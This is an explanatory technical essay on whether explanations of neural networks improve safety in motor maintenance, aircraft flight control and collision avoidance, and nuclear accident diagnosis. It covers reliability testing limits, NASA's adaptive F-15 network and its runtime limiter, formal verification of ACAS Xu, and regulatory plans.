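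None of these results shows that explanations improved a maintenance decision. The 2023 report describes a planned experiment in which staff would decide on maintenance in 12 situations, some with the model's recommendation and some without. It would have recorded accuracy and speed, but its main measure was how confident people felt, which can be high even when they are wrong. The two versions of the screen differed only in whether they showed the recommendation, so the experiment would have tested the recommendation and not the explanation.

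The 2024 report proposed another experiment that would compare a diagnosis alone with one that came with readings and explanations. This would isolate the effect of the explanation, but the proposed measure was trust. Both experiments were still proposals as of that report. A better experiment would combine the two designs and include cases where the model is wrong, since a good explanation should make people *less* likely to follow a bad recommendation.

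### Why not just inspect the motor?

A crew could skip the explanation and inspect the motor after each alarm. Goode and Chow accept that direct inspection costs less than vibration analysis and shows a bearing's condition much more accurately. Hughes and colleagues also account for inspections in their cost formula.

Whether an inspection before the repair is worthwhile depends on the cost of repairing the wrong part. Suppose an inspection costs €500 and repairing the wrong part wastes €3,000. Acting on the explanation without inspecting is cheaper only if the explanation is right more than 83% of the time. If the inspection and the wasted repair would each require an extra stop that costs €1,500 in lost output, the figures become €2,000 and €4,500, and the threshold falls to 56%. Inspection is therefore most worthwhile when the crew can do it without stopping production.

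A related calculation in Walker and colleagues' 2023 report uses invented costs to estimate the value of extra monitoring. Running a fouled pump costs 1,000 and running a healthy one costs 10. If the model diagnoses fouling, planned maintenance costs 100. If it gives the all-clear, the plant can keep the pump running or pay 500 for maintenance anyway. Extra monitoring raises the chance of an all-clear from 40% to 80% and lowers the chance that an all-clear is wrong from 20% to 10%. The report gives expected costs of 824.4 without the extra monitoring and 697.3 with it, a saving of 127.1.

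Those totals add together the costs of *both* options after each diagnosis, although the plant can take only one. If it always takes the cheaper option, the expected costs are

$$0.4\,(0.2 \times 1000 + 0.8 \times 10) + 0.6 \times 100 = 143.2$$

$$0.8\,(0.1 \times 1000 + 0.9 \times 10) + 0.2 \times 100 = 107.2$$

The saving is then 36, so an inspection that provided the same information would be worthwhile only if it cost less than that. That figure is probably too high, because the example assumes that the extra information is good news. A full calculation would also include the times when it was bad.

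An inspection can also happen too early to find a fault. The resistance test that Goode and Chow describe shows whether insulation has worn enough to cause a short, but not whether it soon will. If a crew opens a motor and finds nothing, the crew can't tell a false alarm from an early fault. An explanation that pointed to a slow rise in current at an unchanged load would give the crew a reason to keep watching the winding.

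At Salem, the objection is strongest for fouling, the fault that VIPER's models have the most data on. Fouling raises the inlet pressure, which staff already measure by hand, so they can check a fouling alarm without dismantling anything. A reliable explanation would save more for a diffuser fault, because the diffuser is inside the pump and much harder to inspect, but the models have only those three weeks of data to learn from.

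## Flight control

A flight control system may have to act within a fraction of a second, whereas a maintenance crew can spend an hour studying an explanation before touching the motor. A wrong action in flight can kill people before anyone has time to ask for the reason. To prevent accidents, engineers therefore have to use explanations mostly before takeoff. Testing alone cannot replace those explanations, because no test can run long enough to count the rarest and worst failures.

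### How long a test would have to run

Civil aviation usually requires each system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a single system, and each aircraft has many systems.

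Suppose failures happen at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. After $n$ hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on $\lambda$ is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The system has to run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to bring this bound down to one in a billion. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* includes a related calculation for a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. A tester would wait 1.14 million years on average for one failure, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

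Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from the other direction, by asking what a clean record should lead us to expect. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the system, the chance that it survives another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without a failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

An observer who has seen a flight control system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it a 99% chance of completing the next ten-hour flight without failure, but only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one.

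Fixing faults as they appear doesn't make testing sufficient, because the common faults show up first and the ones that remain are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the tester has to start building confidence again. This problem is probably worse for a neural network than for ordinary software, because retraining can change every weight, whereas a programmer can often repair one line.

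Simulation is faster than flying, but ESA's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) notes that random simulations test only a finite set of points and leave out everything in between. Those gaps would matter less for a steel beam, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. But a network that handles one input correctly may fail on a very similar one, and researchers have repeatedly found such cases.

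Engineers also can't assume that a second network will work whenever the first fails. If each failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But Littlewood and Strigini explain that an input that makes one program fail is probably a difficult one, so it is more likely than usual to make the other fail too.

### What regulators accept instead

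The one-in-a-billion requirement excludes software faults. Regulators judge software mainly by how engineers developed it. According to *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), a report by a group that included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), developers specify the software's behaviour explicitly and trace each requirement down to the design, such as the lines of source code that carry it out. A trained network has no line of code for "climb if the other aircraft is below", so developers can trace that requirement only as far as the weights.

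A good record with earlier products isn't enough to show that a new one is extremely reliable. If a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and we had no opinion of it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After 20 successes, the next product still has a 4.5% chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who claims extreme reliability after a feasible amount of testing must have believed in it strongly before testing began and needs scientific grounds for that belief.

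An explanation is one possible source of such grounds. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, reviewed 83 papers and found that most of the work was on other topics, such as robustness and proofs of safety properties, but they called better interpretability a crucial need for industry. Of the three claims for explanation, the one about hidden faults matters most here. The other kinds of evidence are alternatives to explanation, and two aviation projects show how much engineers can achieve with them.

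### A network that adjusted an F-15 in flight

In the mid-2000s NASA built a neural network into the controls of a heavily modified F-15 fighter. If a control surface jammed or broke, the network was meant to detect that the aircraft no longer responded as it should and adjust the commands until it did, without needing information about what had failed.

The network had no hidden units. For pitch (nose up or down), it multiplied seven inputs by seven weights and added up the results. Separate networks for roll and yaw had six and ten inputs. If $b_i$ is an input, $w_i$ its weight and $z$ the error between the response the pilot should have got and the actual one, the network's correction $u$ and the change in each weight are roughly

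$$u = \sum_i w_i b_i, \qquad \Delta w_i = -G\,\big(z\,b_i + L\,|z|\,w_i\big)\,\Delta t$$

$G$ sets how fast the network learns, and the term with $L$ pulls the weights back towards 0 to keep them from growing without limit. Training continued in flight with a time step $\Delta t$ of 0.0125 seconds, or 80 updates a second. Errors below a set threshold, called the *dead zone*, did not change the weights.

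*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes a test with a simulated jam of the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. With one stuck, pulling back on the stick produced half the usual pitching force and rolled the aircraft. Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the difficulty of holding position from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

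| Position of the jammed surface | Pilot | Without the network | With the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal for level flight | A | 5, then 3 on a later day | 3 |
| Normal for level flight | B | 4 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| 2° off | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° off | B | 3 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| 4° off | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° off | B | 3 | 4 for pitch, 4 for roll |

The network brought no consistent improvement. The pilots generally found pitch more responsive, but pilot B twice got into a rolling oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's movements kept reinforcing each other. Pilot A's first two ratings also show that the comparison is awkward, because the pilot and the network were both adapting to the jam at the same time. Pilot A had learned to fly with the jam without any network, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that pilots were unconsciously moving the stick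 diagonally to compensate.

### An explanation that came after landing

The engineers could explain the oscillation quite precisely. They took the weights recorded at the end of a flight, held them fixed in a mathematical model of the aircraft, then changed them one at a time. The largest contributor was a weight of 0.33 that fed the roll command into the pitch correction. Setting it to 0 restored the model's normal roll response but worsened the stick's unwanted effect on pitch. Changing a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to −0.50 also restored the normal roll response, and they found no drawback.

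Training had not made that change by itself because the recorded errors were too small. The engineers had set the dead zones at 120% of the errors they saw on a healthy aircraft in fairly aggressive manoeuvres. The errors in formation flight stayed below that threshold even during the oscillation, so the weight stopped changing when it still needed adjustment.

Unlike the networks people usually call opaque, this one had no hidden units, so each weight had one fixed meaning. An engineer could read it as easily as the weights of a single unit that predicts motor failure. But the pilot still could not have read an explanation in time, because a twelve-word sentence takes about three seconds to read, and the network updated its weights 240 times in three seconds.

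The explanation was useful to the engineers, though. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, traced much of the trouble to an input that was calculated from the same error that drove the learning. Because the two usually had the same sign, the input's weight tended to grow in only one direction. A delay of four or five time steps between the network and the flight computer made this worse by producing errors that no weight could remove. The team replaced the input, shrank the dead zones and slowed the learning during violent manoeuvres. With the surface jammed at its normal position, the average rating for the formation task was 4 without a network, 5 with the original one and 3 with the redesign. The team cautions that it would need more ratings to be sure, but the largest roll error in another manoeuvre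 also fell by about half.

An explanation of a network that keeps learning soon goes out of date. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth reports tests in which engineers deliberately made the F-15 less stable. With one of the larger changes, the network raised the *phase margin*, a standard measure of how far a control system is from instability, from 17° to 46°. But the weights never settled. When the pilot repeated a manoeuvre, they changed again, so an explanation of the weights after the first manoeuvre would no longer have been accurate after the second. The new weights matched the desired response better but reduced the margin against faster oscillations. The network's inputs included no measurement of stability, so the learning rule did nothing to preserve it.

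### A limit in place of a reason

A set of limits protected the pilot, regardless of why the network gave a command. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes how these limits developed. The network ran on a single processor with no backup, and the worst case was a runaway command that pushed a control surface as far and as fast as it would go. The first safeguard switched back to the conventional controls whenever the aircraft left a permitted range of speeds, angles and accelerations. In simulation this was too slow. The safeguard switched at 6 g (six times the force of gravity), but the aircraft was already pitching up and reached about 10.5 g.

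The team then added a *floating limiter*, which acts on the network's command instead of the aircraft's response. It keeps a window around the current command, within which the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move. The window follows the command slowly, so a command that keeps moving in one direction soon reaches the edge. The limiter then holds it there, stops the learning and starts a timer. If the command is still at the edge after 0.10 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the axis, the conventional controls take over. With this limiter, the simulated runaway peaked at about 2.3 g.

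The team checked the forces on the airframe by simulating each manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a runaway command half a second later in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If a run exceeded 80% of the aircraft's design load, they did not fly that test unless further analysis cleared it. The limiter was sometimes too strict and disconnected a healthy network during an ordinary manoeuvre. According to NASA slides by Bosworth, the only safety disconnections in flight followed very aggressive pilot inputs.

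At that speed, a limiter like this protects the aircraft better than any explanation could, but it needs something safe to fall back on. The F-15's conventional controls could fly the aircraft with every fault in these tests. If real damage left an aircraft that only the network could keep in the air, disconnecting the network would not protect it. Redman and colleagues add that a simple monitor can keep such a system safe only if it detects and intercepts bad behaviour quickly enough. They also concluded that the first uses of machine learning in commercial aviation would be limited to systems that stop learning before they enter service, which rules out a network like NASA's.

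### Learned control since the F-15

Later military projects mostly trained their networks on the ground and relied on a person in the cockpit. In December 2022, the US research agency DARPA and the Air Force began letting AI agents fly the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023, an agent flew it in a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16, and the aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other. Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. Over 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

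In May and June 2025, Saab and the German company Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter with an AI agent called Centaur, which manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated long-range combat and told the pilot when to fire. The pilot on board could take over. In April 2025, a small drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a race in Abu Dhabi. Its neural network sent commands directly to the motors, without a conventional controller in between.

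These flights show that learned control can be skilful, but they provide almost no evidence about rare failures. By the rule above, even 1,000 hours without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that failures happen less than once in about 330 hours. The flights were safe because of the pilots, the limits and, for the drone, having nobody on board. An airliner could also have pilots and limits, but its pilots would have to notice a rare failure after years in which the system had worked perfectly.

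### Networks that advise a turn

A collision-avoidance system is easier for engineers to examine, because they can study its advice one situation at a time. ACAS Xu, a system for uncrewed aircraft, gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated the best advice for a very large number of situations and stored it in a table. The table took up about 2 gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks that imitate it and together take up less than 3 megabytes.

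The system chooses one of 45 networks based on its previous advice and how soon the two aircraft will be at the same height. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network has six hidden layers of 50 units each and scores every possible piece of advice. The system then gives the advice with the lowest score.

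The system acts only when two aircraft meet, so testing can provide stronger evidence of its safety than it can for flight controls. If dangerous encounters happened once in 10,000 flight hours, the system could fail in one of every 100,000 encounters and still fail only once in a billion flight hours. About 300,000 simulated encounters without a failure would support the one-in-100,000 rate, and a computer can run those easily. But the simulated encounters would have to resemble real ones, and cases that fall between the simulated ones would still be untested.

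### How Reluplex proves a property

In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that can check whether a statement about a network of ReLU units holds for every input in a range. Once we know which units are on (those with positive totals), the network is a linear formula, and computers are very good at finding the highest or lowest value of such a formula.

Suppose an output is the sum of two ReLU units whose total inputs are $d - 0.5$ and $0.5 - d$, where $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.5. Thrun's method of tracking ranges can't prove this, because it allows both units to reach 0.5 at once. Reluplex can, by splitting the problem into two cases that cover every value of $d$. If $d$ is at least 0.5, the second unit is off and the output is $d - 0.5$, which is at most 0.5. If $d$ is below 0.5, the first unit is off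 and the output is $0.5 - d$, which is also at most 0.5.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units and so up to $2^{300}$ combinations of on and off, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It first looks for a violation while ignoring the rule that ties each unit's output to its total, then repairs the units that break the rule one at a time. It considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when repeated repairs fail. If it finds no violation, the property holds for the entire range; otherwise, it prints the violation as an example.

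Katz and colleagues tried ten properties, some on a single network and others on most of the 45. These are four of them:

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The other aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer | The advice is not "clear of conflict" | Proved for every network checked |
| The other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | The advice is a strong right turn | Proved |
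| The other aircraft is far away and much slower | "Clear of conflict" does not get the worst score | Violated in nearly every network checked |
| The aircraft are far apart in height and the last advice was a weak left turn | The advice is "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn | Violated |

Some checks took hours or days, and a few did not finish. Programs have improved a lot since then. In an annual competition that began in 2020, the best ones settle almost all of the ACAS Xu questions within about two minutes each. They can also handle some image networks with more than a hundred million weights, but the questions about those networks are much narrower. Typically, the program has to show that small changes to one particular picture can't change its label, and the result doesn't apply to other pictures.

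### Whether a proof can replace an explanation

For an engineer who wants to know whether the network will ever report "clear of conflict" with another aircraft directly ahead, a proof is better than an explanation. It covers every case in the range, and the engineer doesn't need to understand the network's weights. If the check finds a violation, the engineer can examine that specific situation and add it to the training data. Neither result explains why the network advises a strong turn rather than a weak one, but that explanation may be unnecessary if the advice is always right.

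Satisfying the ten properties doesn't guarantee that the system is always right. Each property covers one piece of advice at one moment, but the system's purpose is to prevent collisions, and advice that is sensible at every moment checked can still lead to one. In 2022 Bak and Tran followed the early ACAS Xu networks through whole encounters. They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed instantly, and another aircraft that flew in a straight line, and they still found encounters that ended in a collision.

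The remedy is to prove something about the path, which is harder because each command changes the network's next inputs. ESA describes one method for spacecraft that manoeuvre near each other. The method represents the paths from a region of starting positions as polynomials, with a guaranteed limit on the error. It can then certify a quantity such as the distance of closest approach for every starting point in the region.

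Even a proof of the right property applies only to a description of the aircraft and its surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about software proofs in general, and add that the proofs can contain mistakes. Rounding is one source of error in proofs about neural networks. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that a network could misclassify an image even though a verification program had ruled out that error, because the program's analysis treated numbers as exact while the computer running the network rounded them.

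More seriously, someone has to write the property down. This is feasible for ACAS Xu because it has only five inputs, each with a physical meaning, and a table of the right answers. It would have been much harder in the pneumonia project. Any of its doctors could have written "asthma must not lower the predicted risk", and a program could have checked that, but nobody thought of it until a readable model had learned the opposite. An explanation can reveal a pattern that nobody expected, and a proof can then establish whether the network follows it everywhere. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) likewise lists explainability and verifiability as separate challenges for certification.

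When a network's input is camera images, even a requirement that is obvious to a pilot, such as "stay on the taxiway", is hard to write as a formal property, because no one can specify which combinations of pixels show a taxiway.

### Explanations with a guarantee

One response is to use the same kind of program to produce an explanation. *VeriX* (Wu, 2024) describes a method that finds a small set of pixels that is enough to determine the network's output, as long as the remaining pixels change by no more than a set amount. A sufficient reason is similar, but it allows the remaining pixels to take any value.

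Like the method for decision trees, VeriX drops inputs one at a time, in an order based on how sensitive the output is to each pixel. For each pixel, a verification program checks whether any permitted change to that pixel and the ones already removed could alter the output. If one could, the program supplies an altered image that changes the output, and VeriX keeps the pixel in the explanation; otherwise it leaves the pixel out as irrelevant. An image of 28 × 28 pixels needs 784 of these checks.

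In the flight example, a camera on the right wing of a taxiing aircraft photographs the ground, and a network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre of the taxiway so that a controller can steer it back. In the images Wu shows, the explanation included the centreline and the outline of a more distant line. It also included a patch of bare tarmac at the bottom of the picture, where a line could have been, because the network's estimate depends on where the centreline is absent as well as where it is present.

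A heat map might well have left out the tarmac and looked more convincing as a result. Wu gives an example of a false explanation from another method, Anchors, which picked out the part of a road sign picture that supposedly determined the network's answer, "keep right". When the rest of the picture was replaced, the network classified the image as a "yield" sign with 99.92% confidence. Anchors had offered no guarantee that its explanation was correct.

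The guarantee in VeriX covers small changes in brightness, but not fog, a puddle or a different airport. An engineer on the ground still has to check the explanations one picture at a time, and decide here whether the patch of tarmac makes sense. If the explanation had traced the shadow of the wing, the engineer would have found a hidden fault that no one had thought to write a property about. Helping engineers find such faults is the most useful thing that VeriX adds to a proof.

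### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

European regulators have built this division into their plans. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean, gave explainability two roles, one in showing that a network has learned properly and the other in how people work with it. EASA's own guidance of 2024 separates them as follows:

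| | Development and post-operational explainability | Operational explainability |
|---|---|---|
| For whom | Engineers, regulators and accident investigators | Pilots and air traffic controllers |
| When | Before approval, and after an incident | During the flight |
| What it involves | Methods for examining the network, and recorded data from which investigators can reconstruct its behaviour | Information that the user can understand and act on in the time available |

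Developers also have to decide when to give a pilot an explanation, depending on how urgent the situation is. Sometimes the explanation will have to come in training, before the flight. Pilots of airliners with the current collision-avoidance system, TCAS, are expected to begin responding to its first instruction within about five seconds, which is long enough to glance at a display of the other aircraft but not to weigh the reasons for the instruction.

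In July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen, Germany. The collision-avoidance system TCAS told the crew of one, a Russian airliner, to climb, while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They descended, as did the other aircraft, following its own TCAS, and the collision killed 71 people. Aviation authorities later made it clearer that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it. Pilots can reasonably do that without being given a reason each time, but only because other people have examined the system beforehand and the pilots have learned in general how it works.

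In the F-15 flights, too, the explanation that mattered came after landing, when engineers found it in the recorded data and used it to change the next version. If NASA had recorded only the aircraft's movements and not the neural network's weights, the team would have known that the aircraft oscillated but would have had far more trouble finding out why.

### The rules in 2026

EASA's guidance was not binding, but in November 2025 the agency published its first formal proposal for rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them under their supervision, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The EU's AI Act also affects aircraft through this proposal. The Act requires lawmakers to take its duties for high-risk systems into account when they write aviation rules, but it does not apply those duties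 to aircraft directly.

The FAA has moved more cautiously. Its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles but no new requirements. It treats safety assurance for "learned" AI, which is fixed once training ends, as a separate problem from safety assurance for "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. It proposes working within existing aviation rules where possible and starting with uses where a failure would do little harm.

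By early 2026 neither agency had final rules specifically for machine learning in aircraft. Industry committees in Europe and the US have been preparing a joint technical standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to give developers an agreed process. As Redman and colleagues had expected in 2020, the standard covers only networks that finish training before they enter service.

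## Nuclear plant control

Operators in a nuclear control room often have minutes to respond when something goes wrong. That is far less time than a maintenance crew has, but enough to read a short explanation and check it against other instruments. Whether they need one depends on the network's job, which might be to identify an accident from instrument readings, advise the operators, or move the controls directly. Researchers have trained networks to identify accidents since about 1990. Plants now use AI to advise staff outside the control room, and in 2026 a learned controller adjusted the power of a small research reactor.

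### Networks that identify an accident

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, water at high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators. There it flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water, whose steam drives the turbine. A break in this system can set off many alarms at once, and several kinds of accident begin in much the same way.

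Bartlett (1990), in *Nuclear power plant status diagnostics using simulated condensation*, trained a network to identify normal operation at full power and seven accidents from 27 plant readings. Bartlett and Uhrig (1992), in *Nuclear Power Plant Status Diagnostics Using an Artificial Neural Network*, took their examples from a simulator for training operators. Their accidents were a loss of coolant on the hot or the cold side of the reactor, the ejection of a control rod, a total loss of outside power, a break in the main steam line or the main feedwater line, and a leak in a steam generator tube. They reported good results and called for more research.

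Later networks covered more events. *Nuclear power plant fault-diagnosis using artificial neural networks* (1992) describes one that diagnosed all ten of its test faults and gave a confidence level for each. *Detecting faults in a nuclear power plant* describes a system with two networks, one to detect whether the plant was operating normally and one to identify the problem if it wasn't. The system could diagnose 27 kinds of transient, or departure from steady operation, in simulated readings with up to 3% noise.

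Reifman (1997), in *Neural Networks and their Application to Nuclear Power Plant Diagnosis*, reviewed 34 publications on the subject. Noise was a minor problem, since networks could still classify events when it reached 10%. The larger problems were that a network couldn't explain its decisions, and that its developers had to anticipate every event and usually retrain the whole system to add one. Combinations of faults make events much harder to anticipate, because 27 single faults form 351 possible pairs, and one fault can cancel out another's effect on the readings.

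### How a network can be confident and wrong

Reifman also warned that a network might misclassify, with high confidence, an event it had never trained on. For example, suppose a single logistic unit distinguishes a leak in a steam generator tube from a broken coolant pipe inside the *containment*, the sealed building around the reactor. It has a weight of 6 for radiation in the steam, a weight of −6 for pressure in the containment, and no bias. In a simulated tube leak, the radiation reading is 0.8 and the pressure reading is 0.1, so the total is 4.2 and the output is 0.985 in favour of a tube leak. An event that nobody simulated then produces readings of 2.0 and 0.9. The total rises to 6.6 and the output to 0.999, so the unit classifies this event as a tube leak with more confidence than it did the simulated leak, even though the event is unlike any in its training data.

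Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1995), in *Nuclear Power Plant Transient Diagnostics Using Artificial Neural Networks*, wanted a classifier that would answer "don't know" in such cases. They used a *probabilistic neural network*, which keeps its training cases and measures how close a new case is to them. In its usual form, the score for accident $k$ is

$$s_k(x) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

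where $x$ is the new case, the $x_i$ are the $n_k$ stored cases of that accident, and $\sigma$ sets how near a case has to be to count. If the simulated tube leak above is the only stored one and $\sigma$ is 0.2, the strange event scores about 0.000000000005. Its score for a pipe break is lower still, so the network can answer "don't know". But someone has to choose $\sigma$. If it were 1, the score for a tube leak would be 0.35, and the network might well give that diagnosis again.

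Bartal and colleagues pointed out that closeness can also serve as an explanation, because an operator can call up the stored accident most similar to the current one and judge whether the two are really alike. They tested the method on simulator data for a reactor at San Onofre in California, and combined successive diagnoses during each event to improve accuracy and consistency.

Test scores give little warning of confident mistakes, because the test cases usually come from the same simulator as the training cases. Suppose an ordinary network correctly diagnoses 99% of events of the kinds it trained on, but 5% of real events are of other kinds. It can only answer with a kind it trained on, so it gets all of that 5% wrong. It would then score 99% in testing and 94% in the plant, and about five in six of its mistakes would be on kinds of event that the tests didn't include. Serious accidents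 are so rare that a plant could run for decades without anyone noticing the difference.

Researchers still depend on simulators because real fault data are hard to get. *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants* (2024) used one to simulate three kinds of accident, each with 20 sizes of break, and recorded 26 readings every second. Every run took place at full power, with the fault in the first of the reactor's three cooling loops, so a good result doesn't show how the network would perform at half power or with a break in another loop. The study used 60% of the data for training and split the rest between validation and testing. If it split the data by individual seconds rather than by whole accidents, most test cases would be nearly identical to cases in the training set, which would make the test even easier.

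### What an operator could check

Plants have written procedures for abnormal conditions. Each has *entry conditions*, the readings that tell a crew when to use it. An explanation is most useful if it helps the crew compare the network's diagnosis with these conditions. Three accidents show why the choice of reading matters:

| Reading | Leak in a steam generator tube | Break in a coolant pipe | Break in a steam line inside the containment |
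|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant pressure | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Radiation in the steam | Rises | Normal | Normal |
| Containment pressure | Normal | Rises | Rises |
| Steam pressure | No sharp fall | No sharp fall | Falls sharply |

If a network diagnoses a tube leak and its attribution scores point to falling coolant pressure, the operator learns very little, because the pressure falls in all three accidents. If the scores point to radiation in the steam, the operator can check the radiation monitor and the procedure for tube leaks.

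*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) presents a control-room screen designed around checks like this. The screen first shows the most likely condition and the number of the matching procedure. The operator can then open a list of other candidates with the model's confidence in each, and see which readings contributed to the diagnosis. The screen also compares the procedure's entry conditions with the current readings, flags instruments that may be faulty, and estimates the time left before the reactor shuts down automatically.

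The comparison with the entry conditions is probably the most valuable part, because those conditions come from the people who wrote the procedure. Attribution scores describe the network, so they can make a wrong diagnosis look reasonable. A faulty instrument could still mislead both the network and the operator, so the screen also has to check the instruments. Cho and Lee's paper covers the screen's design, not its effect on operators' decisions.

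Other researchers have added attribution to existing models. Najar and Wang (2024) proposed explanations for accident diagnosis because operators may distrust a model they can't follow. Kotla, Gursel and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Identification of Human Errors in Nuclear Power Plants*, applied LIME and Shapley values to models that detect operators' errors. They concluded that the explanations could "potentially" help operators understand those errors, but the models alone can't support a stronger conclusion.

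After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, plants adopted emergency procedures that start from symptoms, such as a loss of cooling, so that operators can protect the core before they know what has broken. These procedures limit the harm from a wrong diagnosis, as long as operators follow them.

### Whether explanations help crews

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) set two requirements for automation in a nuclear plant. Operators must be able to understand and predict what it does, and the plant's owner and the regulator must be able to find out why a failure happened. Designers sometimes aim instead for automation so smooth that users don't notice it. The paper's example is MCAS, a function that pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX. Its developers intended it to be invisible to pilots, and it contributed to two crashes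 that killed 346 people.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* covers three experiments with licensed crews in full-scale simulators. In two of them, the screens showed the workings of automatic functions, such as interlocks, that control individual components. In the third, an automatic system carried out whole procedures and had its own display. The experiments were close to real working conditions, but functions of this kind usually follow rules that engineers wrote, so showing how they work is much easier than explaining a trained network.

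Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests, mostly in military tasks, of the leading theory of how to display an automated system's reasoning. More information improved people's performance in some tests but not in others. One study found that it slightly improved their awareness of the situation, while another found no effect. *Let people fail!* (2024) used a simplified power plant to study how explanations from a computer or a robot affect learning. It deliberately chose people who knew nothing about the task, so its results are a poor guide to how a licensed crew would treat bad advice.

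A better test would measure which advice the crew rejects. Let $p$ be the share of events that the network diagnoses correctly, and suppose the crew would follow every diagnosis if it came without an explanation. With explanations, the crew rejects a share $c$ of the wrong diagnoses and a share $w$ of the right ones. If following a wrong diagnosis does $K$ times as much harm as rejecting a right one, explanations help when

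$$(1-p)\,c\,K > p\,w$$

Suppose explanations expose half the mistakes of the network that is right 94% of the time. If rejecting a correct diagnosis is as harmful as following a wrong one ($K = 1$), the explanations help overall only if the crew rejects less than about 3% of the correct diagnoses. If following a wrong diagnosis is ten times as harmful, the limit rises to about 32%. Researchers could measure $c$ and $w$ directly, because operators already train in simulators, where an instructor can pair any accident with a wrong diagnosis.

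### What plants use today

The most widely adopted AI in US nuclear plants searches documents. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) describes an early example at Diablo Canyon in California. Its supplier, Atomic Canyon, began by downloading about 53 million pages of public documents from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company and three industry groups made a similar tool, NIVA, available to nuclear plants across the US. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, one part of NIVA answers questions using regulations and technical reports, and another covers past operating experience.

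Nearly all 94 US reactors have had the chance to adopt AI this year and most have done so, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). But the same article says that NIVA and a competing product "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Staff can check the answers by opening the documents, as they can with VIPER's search of maintenance records. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes worldwide adoption as still at an early stage, with pilot projects and limited use.

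### A learned controller on a research reactor

PUR-1 is a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes an experiment in which computers in Idaho adjusted the reactor's power through a cloud service in Virginia. The team started with a conventional automatic control loop, then added a model trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a controller learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score. The system calculated how to move an auxiliary control rod to smooth out small fluctuations in power, and nobody at the reactor had to move a rod by hand. The reactor's own safety controls could override the system throughout.

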